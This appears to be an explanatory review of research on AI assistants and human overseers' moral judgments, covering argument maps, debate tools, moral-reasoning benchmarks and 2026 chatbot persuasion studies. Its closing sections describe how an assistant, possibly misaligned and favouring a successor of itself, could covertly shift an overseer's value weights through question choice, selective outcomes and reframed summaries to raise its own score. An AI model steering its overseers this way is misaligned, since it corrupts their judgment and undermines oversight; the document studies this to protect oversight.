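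They also compared essays by 15 seminar students with essays by 44 students from a lecture course who had done the same reading. A grader who didn't know who wrote each essay scored the seminar students higher for structure, accuracy and understanding, with an overall effect size of 0.87.

The students weren't assigned to the groups at random, and the control students had no special training in analysing arguments. As Cullen and colleagues acknowledge, the study therefore can't separate the effect of the diagrams from that of a small, demanding course with a great deal of feedback. They also give a reason to doubt the earlier results. Most earlier studies used the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, and when students in recent studies took both that and the law school test, the effects were a third as large on the law school test.

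The seminar's texts included some on moral questions, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's defense of abortion and Philippa Foot's paper on killing and letting die. But the researchers measured whether students understood such arguments, not whether their moral views became more consistent or better supported. A student could map Thomson's argument accurately without knowing how much weight to give its premises. Van Gelder's pooled studies measured general critical thinking, so they don't show whether moral views improved either.

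Overseers would also use maps differently. The Princeton students spent about 5.5 hours a week on problem sets and typically another three in a seminar, or roughly 100 hours over the course. They drew the maps themselves, and their instructors avoided explaining the readings to them. An overseer who spends ten minutes reading a map drawn by an assistant gets none of that practice. Having the overseer draw the map and the assistant comment on it would be closer to how the students learned. Van Gelder says that too few teachers are skilled enough to give good feedback and that automated feedback is needed, which a language model could now attempt.

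### Arguing with an opponent made to order

An argument map can include an objection without making anyone take it seriously. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CONSIDER, a prototype in which a language model argues against the user. It covers highly polarising subjects such as abortion, immigration and war, which people increasingly avoid discussing because doing so can lose them friends or damage their reputation.

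The aim is value clarification. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues take their reasoning from John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* that an opposing view may be true, may be partly true, or, even if entirely wrong, may help people understand their own view better by making them answer it. The two sides don't have to agree for any of these benefits to occur.

The researchers contrast this with chatbots designed to make people's opinions more moderate. If someone moves from 7 to 4 on a scale of attitudes to immigration, we can't tell from the score whether they reconsidered, grew tired, or deferred to a chatbot that sounded authoritative.

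A session with CONSIDER has five stages. The user picks a topic and narrows it to a concrete question, such as whether a particular action in a war was justified. A model then asks what they believe, why, and how strongly, and writes a summary for them to correct or confirm. A second model uses the summary to write a profile of a realistic opponent, including the opponent's core values, non-negotiable commitments and main reason for rejecting the user's position. A third model argues with the user from that profile. Finally, other models analyse the transcript to identify where the two sides agreed, how willing the user was to admit uncertainty, and which moral concerns came up most.

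Writing the profile before the argument starts is meant to prevent sycophancy. A model that made up its position during the argument might drift towards the user's wording and defend a weak version of the other side. The opponent also has instructions to find out whether a disagreement is about facts or values, the distinction an overseer needs.

If someone adapted CONSIDER for the choice between A and B, an approver who gives usefulness a weight of 0.60 might face an opponent who would never release a system with a safety score below 65. The opponent could ask whether the approver expects fewer breaches than the testers do or minds each one less. The approver might keep the same weight but understand much better why they hold it, which CONSIDER's designers would count as a success.

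An opponent who always takes the other side could still sway people's choices. An approver at 0.57 would hear the case for B, while one at 0.55 would hear the case for A. If the arguments had even a small effect, the two could swap choices without either learning that they had been nearly indifferent. Hearing both cases would be fairer when the choice is close.

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues name seven risks. Users may come to prefer arguing with a machine to arguing with people (displacement). They may let the system form their beliefs for them (belief offloading), for example by adopting the wording of its summary. The AI opponents may represent only a narrow range of moral views (homogeneity of values). The disagreement may harden the user's position (the entrenchment paradox) or become a contest (play-to-win engagement). It may also distress vulnerable users, and the tool may encourage people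 to treat social problems as technical ones.

Homogeneity is probably the most serious of these for overseers, because an approver who rebuts the only opponent the model can generate may feel more confident than they should. CONSIDER also can't search for evidence, so it is poorly equipped to settle the factual part of a disagreement.

The list of risks came from a February 2026 seminar where 16 experts tried the prototype, which is the only testing Hohnen-Ford and colleagues report. They call for controlled experiments on whether people understand their own and opposing positions better afterwards, and for longer studies of whether people become more willing to discuss such subjects with others.

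### Group statements and human committees

Other tools work with groups. One is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024. According to Hohnen-Ford and colleagues, it uses language models to draft and repeatedly refine a statement meant to represent a group's collective view while preserving the minority's criticisms.

When structured disagreement aims for a statement that the group endorses, endorsement is a poor measure of whether anyone's moral reasoning has improved. People may support a statement because they understand each other or because it is vague enough to suit everyone. Two approvers with weights of 0.50 and 0.60 could both endorse "safety comes first, but usefulness matters too" and then release different systems. Such statements help a group find common ground, but an overseer who has to set a weight needs to know where the group still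 differs.

Rivelli (2025), in *AIMED*, proposes a procedure that gives the AI a role in drafting options but none in choosing between them. It has four stages:

1. Researchers use text-analysis software to map the existing literature on a problem, with an AI helping to interpret the results. They write a brief on the ambiguities and conflicts of value.
2. A small group of experts states the moral principle that should guide the decision. A language model then drafts several competing proposals for applying it, each written as a step-by-step rule.
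3. A committee of different people, with no AI present, compares the proposals. It can choose one, amend it or reject them all, and it must record its reasons and any dissent.
4. The organisation monitors what happens and must revise or withdraw the rule if the results differ from what justified it.

One proposal for choosing between systems A and B might be to reject any system with a safety score below 65 and release the most useful one left, which would be B. Another might be to release the system with the higher total at a weight of 0.60, which would be A. The committee can then debate two definite rules and test them on other cases.

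Rivelli reserves the third stage for humans because he thinks an AI's output can't justify a moral claim. In his view, a model can produce text that looks like a good reason, but only a person can adopt it and take responsibility for it. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) hold in *Beyond Ethical Alignment* that the validity of moral reasoning doesn't depend on who or what produced it. This is compatible with Rivelli's position, because even when a machine writes a sound argument, someone must still answer for the decision to act on it.

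The committee might approve whatever the AI drafted. Rivelli calls this the most serious practical objection. He replies that the committee has several options to compare, that flaws are easier to find in a step-by-step rule than in persuasive prose, and that members must write a justification that stands on its own. These precautions are sensible, but he offers a philosophical proposal and no trial. The AI also still influences which options reach the committee, even when it is not in the room. If it wrote every draft on the assumption that A and B were the only candidates, the committee would have to think of system C unaided.

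### How well models argue about morals

CONSIDER and AIMED both rely on a model to produce good moral arguments. Galatolo and colleagues built a benchmark, AMAeval, to test this ability. They divide moral reasoning into two steps. The first turns a general value, such as "safety", into a rule for the situation, such as "do not release a system that exceeds its permissions". The second checks whether an action follows that rule.

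The researchers used versions of GPT-4o to generate moral dilemmas with chains of reasoning, some sound and some merely plausible. People with at least graduate-level education rated the reasoning. In half of the benchmark, the tested models had to match those ratings. In the other half, they wrote their own reasoning, and a smaller model trained on the human ratings scored it.

On the first step, which had five possible ratings, the best model gave the same rating as the human judges 42% of the time. On the second step, where the reasoning was rated either correct or incorrect, the best figure was 71%. The models also did better on the second step when they wrote the reasoning themselves, with top scores of 98% against 80% on the first. But the model that graded this written reasoning agreed with human ratings only 75% of the time when the researchers tested it, so the 98% score mainly shows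 that the grading model accepted the answers.

Qwen 2.5-32B had the highest overall score, 62.19. The score combines several measures and subtracts a penalty, so it doesn't mean the model reasoned correctly 62% of the time. The benchmark covered only open models and left out those trained to reason at length, so the best models of 2026 would probably do better. The models were worse at turning values into rules than at applying a rule they already had. This gap may matter more than the scores, because an assistant would fill in a map's unstated premises by turning values into rules.

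In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues tested newer systems, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. They collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six well-known dilemmas, such as whether to steal food or break a promise. Other language models sorted the responses into the six stages of moral development proposed by psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, which run from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to applying universal principles.

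The judges placed 86% of the responses in the top two stages, compared with about 20% of human adults in the researchers' reference figures. Each model also stayed at nearly the same stage in all six dilemmas. The researchers suggest that training has taught models to sound like mature moral thinkers without the reasoning that such language normally reflects, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

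The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. A model that reasoned well might also appeal to principles every time, and two answers at the same stage can contain different arguments. Kasat and colleagues concede that the top stages resemble what developers train models to say, which may make part of their interpretation circular.

They also found, more worryingly, that some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave high-minded reasons for choices that fitted a lower stage, though most models' reasons and choices broadly matched. An overseer can look for such a mismatch by changing the fact that a reason depends on. If an assistant recommends B because breaches are irreversible, the overseer can ask what it would recommend if staff could undo every breach within a minute. If it still recommends B with equal confidence, irreversibility probably wasn't the reason for its recommendation.

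### When the better argument wins

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether training a small model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue better would also make it judge better. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that nobody could fulfil both duties in any of them. The model argued each dilemma from five ethical perspectives, such as utilitarianism, writing eight answers each time. It then compared its own answers in pairs, and the training rewarded those it judged to be better argued.

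Its taste in arguments was similar to people's. On a separate set of arguments that people had rated, it chose the one they preferred in 78.5% of the pairs where it gave a consistent verdict, and in 93.3% where their preference was strongest. The researchers then compared the model's moral judgments before and after training:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
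| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with whoever was telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model was more decisive and more consistent, but its judgment hadn't improved. It used "must" and "should" more often and "because" and "though" less. It still tended to side with whichever party in a dispute told the story, and it became slightly more likely to accept a user's assumptions. Its accuracy on fables fell only a little, and the researchers trained each version only once, at a single model size. But all three versions became more consistent without showing better judgment.

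This supports the objection that overseers shouldn't use AI-written arguments at all because a polished case may win on style. An overseer who sides with the better-argued of two cases is applying much the same standard that this training rewarded. Putting the cases into a map removes some of the polish, because each claim has to stand alone in its box. Some remains, since "A exposes the public to irreversible harm" and "A sometimes exceeds its permissions" could describe the same breach. A side with six boxes may also look stronger than a side with two, even if the six repeat one point.

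A map also contains only the reasons its author chose to include. If the assistant leaves out that staff would have to re-check everything A does, the approver will be missing an important reason to choose B, even if every claim in the map is true and every inference is valid. Someone trying to reach reflective equilibrium can only reconcile the considerations they are aware of.

The reply is that people can correct a written map in ways they can't correct a conversation. *Exploring the Effects of Argument Map-Supported Online Group Debate Activities* notes that a map leaves a record of the argument, which gives people time to think, and Cullen and colleagues point out that such diagrams are easy to share and modify. A staff member who would have to do the re-checking could add the missing box in a minute. A colleague who rejects claim 2c can mark their disagreement there without having to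 dispute the whole conclusion.

This works only if the person reading the map knows what is missing, and the approver often won't. Participants in Li, Tamkin and colleagues' study, for example, overestimated how much their own paragraphs covered. If the approver and a colleague each sketch even a rough map before asking for the assistant's, the approver will at least have two lists of reasons that the assistant didn't choose.

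## How far can a chatbot move the values of the person it talks to?

An overseer can see which reasons an argument map contains, but may not notice when an assistant in conversation raises considerations one at a time and leaves out those that point the other way. Experiments from 2026 show that chatbots instructed to argue for a moral position can change people's judgments, and that some of the change can last for weeks. It is less clear how much an ordinary assistant would change a trained evaluator's judgments, or whether the participants' judgments got worse.

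Earlier work mostly concerned politics. Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* describes two papers from December 2025. One found that a brief exchange with a chatbot shifted voters' preferences about candidates and policies. The other found that the most persuasive chatbots shared many facts, but those that gave the most information also made the most inaccurate claims.

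Moral judgments might be harder to shift. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons on both sides. People resist moral persuasion when they suspect a hidden motive, and a machine may seem to have none. But moral judgment depends heavily on emotion, and people tend to distrust algorithms, perhaps most of all about right and wrong.

### Five minutes with an ethics coach

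Yue Teng and colleagues recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong for the experiment in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Participants read eight short descriptions of bad behavior, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. They rated how immoral each behavior was, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely), and how much punishment it deserved. After each pair of ratings, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud and reading its replies, and then rated the same behavior again. About two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight again.

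In four of the eight conversations, the chatbot tried to change the immorality rating. It argued for leniency if the participant's rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and in a random direction if it was exactly 5. Its instructions described it as an ethics coach with a "neutral position" and told it never to reveal which way it was pushing. To raise a rating, it brought up considerations such as foreseeable harm and irreversible consequences. To lower one, it brought up the person's motives and the pressure they were under. These could all be fair points, but the participant mainly heard one side. In the other four conversations, a different chatbot discussed something unrelated to morals, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

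| Average immorality rating | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Chatbot discussed something else | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

These figures come from only 26 people, because the other 21 who returned had given no rating below 5 for the chatbot to raise. Among all 47, the chatbot's arguments for leniency lowered the average rating from 7.48 to 6.98, and two weeks later it was 6.81. Punishment ratings moved much less consistently. Across both directions, they shifted slightly right after the conversation, but the shift had disappeared by the follow-up. The chatbot was instructed to target only immorality, so it may not have tried to change views about punishment.

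Teng and colleagues describe some of these effects as very large. The largest is reported as 2.07 standard deviations in the abstract and 2.27 in the results section. It was a rise of about 1.5 points out of a possible 8 on the rating scale. This amounts to so many standard deviations partly because the starting ratings were all below 5, which limits how spread out they could be. Dividing the average change by the standard deviation of the starting ratings gives about 1.65, which is lower than either published figure.

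### Would the ratings have moved anyway?

The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, which is also where ratings tend to drift by chance, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose a participant's answers about the teacher vary between 5 and 7 and average 6. On a day when they say 7, the chatbot argues for leniency. The next time they answer, they will say 6 on average, even if they ignored the chatbot.

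Teng and colleagues divided the control ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Neither group had changed significantly straight after the conversation, while the ratings that the chatbot argued about had. This is good evidence of an immediate effect.

The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. By the two-week follow-up, control ratings that started above 5 had also fallen significantly, even though no one had argued for leniency. The researchers point out that ratings after persuasion held steady over the same two weeks. But to show that persuasion lasted, they would need to compare the total change, from the first rating to the last, with the change in control ratings that started equally high. They checked only the two parts of that period separately. Some of the leniency that remained after two weeks may therefore be drift that would have happened anyway.

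Their overall comparison of the two chatbots doesn't solve this problem. It counts a change in a rating as persuasion if the rating moved in the chatbot's direction, which nearly always means towards the middle. For control ratings, it counts only whether they went up or down, so drifts towards the middle from above and below cancel out. The difference at follow-up was also only just significant (p = 0.043), after the researchers removed two outliers.

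Another limitation is that the control group chatted about cats instead of the teacher. Spending five minutes thinking about the teacher may make someone's views less extreme, even if they don't hear a one-sided case. A control chatbot that asked even-handed questions about the same behavior would have shown how much of the change came from the arguments.

### Two chatbots with different moral theories

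Lyu and colleagues avoided the drift problem by assigning the direction of influence at random. They built two versions of GPT-4o. One reasoned from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong because they break a moral rule, however much good they do. The other reasoned from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall.

In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed all 20 with one of the two chatbots and judged each dilemma again after discussing it. Two weeks later, they judged the dilemmas alone once more. The discussions were fairly short, with about 49 exchanges per person, or two or three per dilemma.

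The researchers measured people's moral leanings with a method called process dissociation. Counting how often someone accepts harming one person to save several wouldn't show whether they care about saving the most lives or just aren't much troubled by harming people. The method therefore uses ten dilemmas in which the harm does more good than bad, so utilitarianism and deontology conflict, and ten in which a similar harm isn't worth it, so it is wrong under both theories.

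Let U be the probability that a person decides by the consequences. If they don't, let D be the probability that they reject the harm because of what it is. When the theories conflict, the person can reject the harm only for the second reason. When the theories agree, either reason will do:

P(reject, theories conflict) = (1 − U) × D

P(reject, theories agree) = U + (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the first line from the second gives U, and dividing the first line by 1 − U gives D.

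Someone who rejects the harm in 5 of the 10 dilemmas where the theories conflict and 9 of the 10 where they agree has a U of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and a D of 0.5 / 0.6 ≈ 0.83. Someone who also rejects 5 where the theories conflict, but only 6 where they agree, has a U of 0.1 and a D of about 0.56, so they care less about both consequences and rules. Counting only the rejections in the dilemmas where the theories conflict would have given these two people the same score. D can't be calculated for someone who always decides by the consequences, because 1 − U is then zero, and Lyu and colleagues had to exclude a few such people.

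Each chatbot moved people towards its own theory. On a standardised scale, where one unit is about one standard deviation, the deontological chatbot raised the average D score by 0.83 and the utilitarian one raised the average U score by 0.84. Two weeks later, the scores were still 0.60 and 0.68 above where they had started. Neither chatbot significantly changed the score for the other theory. The two groups started with almost the same scores, so chance drift can't easily explain why their scores diverged.

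Participants in Lyu and colleagues' study judged the same 20 dilemmas in all three sessions. Someone who remembered deciding that a particular sacrifice was wrong could give the same answer without having adopted any general principle. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalized the arguments, and they may be right, but new dilemmas in the last session would have tested this better.

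### From dilemmas to policies

The second study tested whether the influence spreads to subjects the chatbot never mentioned. It had 274 American participants, including a control group who judged the dilemmas alone. Everyone then rated 11 hypothetical policies, such as compulsory vaccination, a ban on most private gun ownership, full freedom of choice on abortion, and the use of torture to interrogate terrorists.

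The chatbots again moved people's leanings, by 0.67 to 0.77 standard deviations compared with the control group. This time the deontological chatbot also made people less utilitarian. Lyu and colleagues estimated that by making people more deontological, it lowered their willingness to vote for each of the 11 policies and their agreement with 10 of them. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant effect of this kind on any policy.

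The 11 policies have no common political direction, so the deontological chatbot didn't push people to the left or the right. The researchers suggest that it made people more reluctant to take part in something that might be wrong, and voting for a new policy feels more like taking part than leaving things alone does. If that is right, an approver who spent an hour discussing moral rules with such a chatbot might become less willing to release either system A or system B, even if the conversation never mentioned either one.

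The estimates were modest, mostly between 0.2 and 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. They depend on a statistical model in which the chatbot changes people's leanings and the leanings then change their views on policy. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random but not the leanings, so another difference between more and less deontological people could account for part of the estimated effect of leanings on policy views.

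### Arguing with someone's first answer

An assistant can also argue against an answer a person has already given. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83, who judged two versions of the trolley problem. In one, pulling a switch diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge. Each participant then watched a recording of ChatGPT writing an argument against their answer, read the argument aloud and judged the dilemma again.

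About 32% of participants reversed their answer on the switch dilemma, and 37% on the footbridge dilemma. Older people reversed more often than younger ones (39% against 23% on the switch, and 41% against 32% on the footbridge), but these differences could have been due to chance. On the footbridge, the older people who reversed had lower scores on nearly all the cognitive tests than the older people who didn't. The effect of age is hard to separate from that of experience with language models, since 84% of the younger group had used one before and only 12% of the older group had.

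No group judged the dilemmas twice without reading a counterargument, so some of these people might have changed their answers anyway. In Boerstler and colleagues' kidney experiments, people departed from their usual answer to controversial pairs 10 to 15% of the time without anyone arguing with them. A reversal could also be a small step, from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate" on a six-point scale. But the experimenter reminded people of their first answer before they read the counterargument, which should have made accidental changes rarer.

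The most useful result for overseers is that people who had found a judgment difficult were more likely to reverse it in both dilemmas. In the switch dilemma, people who had felt less confident were also more likely to reverse their judgment. An approver weighing unfamiliar outcomes is likely to feel similar difficulty and doubt. Tamura and colleagues warn against treating the reversals as mistakes, because neither dilemma has an agreed answer and some people may have changed their minds for good reasons.

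### Against debaters and fundraisers

The largest of these experiments compares AI with skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most conversations, the person first rated a proposed British policy from 0 to 100, and then either a human or one of several leading AI models tried to persuade them to support it. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. They measured persuasion against a control group who had chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

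The AI models raised support by about 14 points. Members of the public raised it by 4.7, professional fundraisers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the policies, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after practising against the AI, they raised support by 9.7 points, which was not a significant improvement.

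The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It answered in under a second with messages averaging 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it did no better than the debaters who had practised. Under those limits, it also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

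These results may reflect changes in factual sub-judgments more than changes in values. Someone who hears 37 claims about a policy may come to support it because they now expect it to work better, while caring about the same things as before. Hackenburg and colleagues measured only overall support, so they can't separate changes in factual beliefs from changes in values. An approver could likewise switch from B to A after hearing many false claims about how rarely A exceeds its permissions, while giving usefulness the same weight as before. That would be a serious error, but better test results could correct it.

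The effect extended to real money in a separate test, where people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more on average, and those who talked to a professional fundraiser gave 7 pence more.

### How long the change lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone again in September 2026. Among the people who rated the policies a second time, the AI's original effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had gone from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity test, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

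| | Time since the conversation | Share of the shift remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues, strictness | 2 weeks | 118% |
| Teng and colleagues, leniency | 2 weeks | 134% |
| Lyu and colleagues, deontological | 2 weeks | 72% |
| Lyu and colleagues, utilitarian | 2 weeks | 81% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The figures above 100% are the ones that chance drift could have inflated. The others are consistent with most of a shift lasting a few weeks and little of it lasting a year, but the experiments differed in subject as well as timing. None of them tracked moral judgments for more than two weeks.

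Overseers may consult an assistant many times, so one conversation could shift their values before the effect of the last has worn off. If every conversation moves someone by the same amount, s, and a fraction k of the accumulated shift survives until the next one, the total approaches s / (1 − k). With a conversation every two weeks and k = 0.72, it would level off at about 3.6 times the effect of a single conversation. This estimate is probably too high, because people get used to arguments they have heard before and have less room to move each time. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the things that still need testing.

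### Assistants with no instructions to persuade

Most overseers would use an ordinary assistant, which has no secret instructions to make them stricter. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested a situation closer to this. In the study, 336 people decided whether to change American defense spending while talking to a neutral chatbot or to one of two that framed the subject in terms of particular values. People who talked to a value-framed chatbot made significantly different budget choices from those who talked to the neutral one, even though the chatbots used neither open partisanship nor misinformation. Because the neutral chatbot discussed the same subject, this comparison isolates the effect of framing better than a control conversation about cats could, but the framing was still deliberate.

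Other research suggests that influence doesn't have to be deliberate. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports that popular chatbots' summaries of historical events, written in reply to simple questions, can shift people's social and political opinions. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, reports that this happens even when the question is neutral and the facts are accurate. Rahman and colleagues' study comes closest to testing this for values. Ordinary chatbots acting as thinking partners shifted people towards self-interested values, but the shift lasted only until about the next task. Li and colleagues found no such influence from GPT-4's questions about stolen bread, though they could have missed a modest effect.

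Ordinary models have moral leanings. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that they consistently favor inaction over action in moral dilemmas and answer "no" more often than "yes". An approver who asks "Should I release system A?" may therefore get a "no" partly because of both biases. If the approver asks "Should I hold system A back?", the bias toward inaction favors "yes" while the other bias favors "no". The wording of the question could then affect the advice as much as the facts about the system do.

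### Whether people notice

Teng and colleagues' participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the one that discussed cats and dogs. The researchers infer that people were unaware of the influence. The ratings don't quite show that, because a person can realise that someone is trying to persuade them and still find the arguments good. Asking participants afterwards whether the chatbot had been pushing them, and in which direction, would have been more informative.

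Hackenburg and colleagues have stronger evidence that people miss false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how much people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims, just as they did from accurate ones.

A general distrust of AI seems to offer people little protection against its influence. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that people rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI but were equally persuaded by both on everyday moral dilemmas. In another experiment, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, although obviously absurd reasons may have made it less so. The researchers think people accept moral advice that seems good enough unless they notice something obviously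 wrong with it. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports a similar gap between trust and influence among 6,896 people in 12 countries. In Tamura and colleagues' experiment, too, people's general trust in AI didn't predict whether they reversed their answers.

Warning people that a chatbot might be biased may not protect them. In a University of Washington study, 299 Democrats and Republicans used versions of ChatGPT, some of which had hidden political instructions. People who discussed an obscure subject such as covenant marriage with a biased version were influenced by it, but the researchers had not told them it might be biased, according to PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political*. GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection* suggests that teaching people about AI could help. However, Teng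 and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after an explicit warning. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that labeling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive. Neither result comes from a conversation about someone's own values, where a warning might work better or worse.

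### Would overseers move as far?

None of these experiments tested people whose job is to evaluate AI systems. Overseers can take longer than five minutes, talk to colleagues and look things up, and they may have to justify their decisions in writing. Knowledge might also help them resist persuasion. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the policy and 7.0 among those who knew less. But this difference is small, and someone who specializes in AI testing may have no particular expertise in how much a breach of permissions matters.

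The experiments also don't show that people's judgments got worse. Someone who had dismissed the teacher's ruler as trivial might be right to take it more seriously after thinking about the student. But Lyu and colleagues' first study gives some reason for concern. A random draw decided which chatbot each person talked to, and people who had started with similar views came away leaning in opposite directions. If the dilemmas have right answers, the two groups can't both have moved towards them where they now disagree. If more than one answer is reasonable, neither group has to be mistaken, but a participant who learned about the draw would have to accept that they could easily have ended up with the other view. An overseer in that position would have good reason to hear the other chatbot's case before settling on a weight.

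Nobody has measured how far a chatbot can move a value weight, but suppose it could raise an approver's weight on usefulness by as much as the AI raised support for policies, about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. An approver who started at 0.30 would still choose B, but one who started at 0.45 would move to 0.58 and release A. If the shift then faded as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, the second approver's weight would fall to about 0.47 within ten months. They would prefer B again, but A would have been in use all that time.

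## Why would an assistant steer its overseer's values?

Most of the chatbots that moved people's moral judgments did so because researchers had instructed them to. An overseer's assistant would have no such instructions, but it could still steer the overseer's values because of leanings already in the model, because its training rewarded approval, or because it has a goal of its own. Steering is more serious in oversight than in ordinary advice, since the overseer's values affect how well the assistant or its successor scores.

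### One conversation, several possible causes

Suppose the approver choosing between systems A and B gives usefulness a weight of 0.60, so A leads by 78 to 76. The assistant asks whether a system they approved has ever exceeded its permissions, who had to clean up afterwards, and what might have happened if nobody had noticed. The approver answers truthfully, remembers two bad weeks, and lowers the weight to 0.50. B now leads by 77.5 to 75. The assistant has said nothing false, but if it had also asked about the people who go without help when a less useful system is released, the approver might have kept the weight at 0.60.

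A built-in leaning could explain this. Perhaps the model learned from many accounts of accidents and few of missed benefits, so it asks everyone about harms. Ordinary models do have moral leanings, such as the preference for inaction Dolan reported. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked eight models for their views on moral dilemmas with no agreed answer, using a seven-point scale. Before anyone argued with it, GPT-5.4's most likely answer was at one end of the scale in about 63% of the dilemmas.

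Training on human approval could produce the same conversation. If people gave higher ratings to assistants that asked about their bad experiences, training would favor those questions regardless of how they changed the weight people gave to different values.

Finally, a misaligned assistant might ask about harms because it favors B, perhaps because B is a newer version of itself. If it favored A, it would ask about delays instead. This cause has the least evidence. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 partly over unauthorized behavior, but a model can exceed its permissions without deceiving anyone or trying to change their values.

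The approver couldn't tell from the transcript alone which explanation was right, although the remedies differ. A balanced list of questions would offset a leaning, and developers could stop rewarding approval if that was the cause. But a misaligned assistant might respond to either measure by finding another way to get the result it favors.

Asking the assistant why it chose its questions may not help either. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on simulated users' approval, then gave them a private scratchpad. Some of the reasoning looked like deliberate manipulation, but more often the models constructed justifications for whatever their training had rewarded.

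### When the overseer's weights become the standard

Normally, a developer who wants a higher score from an approver has to build a better system. If the system can also influence the approver's weights, it has a second way to raise its score.

At a weight of 0.50, system A scores 75. Its developers could raise that to 78 by improving its safety score from 60 to 66:

0.50 × 90 + 0.50 × 66 = 78

The score would also reach 78 if the approver's weight on usefulness rose to 0.60:

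0.60 × 90 + 0.40 × 60 = 78

Changing the approver's weight helps A more than having its developers improve its safety. Both routes give A the same score, but changing the weight also lowers B's from 77.5 to 76, so A leads by 2 points instead of half a point. A training process that uses the approver's current weight would reward both routes equally, although only the developers' work makes A safer.

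If a system scores u for usefulness and s for safety, raising the weight on usefulness by Δw changes its total by (u − s) × Δw. A rise of 0.10 gains A 3 points and loses B 1.5, while a system that scored 80 on both would gain nothing. The further apart a system's two scores are, the more it has to gain from influencing the approver.

The loop arises only if the assistant has a stake in the result. An assistant from an unrelated company might have no stake, but its leanings and its training on approval could still affect the weights.

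### Where influence can enter

An assistant can influence an overseer's weights at several points without making an argument:

- It chooses the questions and their order. An approver who has just described a breach may answer a general question about safety differently from one who has just described a delay.
- It suggests considerations. Mentioning that breaches are hard to reverse, but not that delays can be too, leaves the approver to notice the omission.
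- It selects outcomes to show, such as only the simulated months without a breach.
- It summarizes what the person said. "I'd usually put safety first" can become "You put safety first", and the approver may then defend the stronger version as their own.

These influences can add up. If three of them each lower the approver's weight by 0.02, the weight falls from 0.60 to 0.54 and the choice changes from A to B. The approver might not notice any one of these shifts, and might think each one reasonable if they did.

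### Changing people to make them easier to predict

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that improve their scores by changing the people they serve. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system's own behavior causes in the data it receives. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks more accurately by learning readers' interests better, or by changing those interests until clicks are easier to predict. Such shifts can also be good, as when a collision warning makes drivers crash less often.

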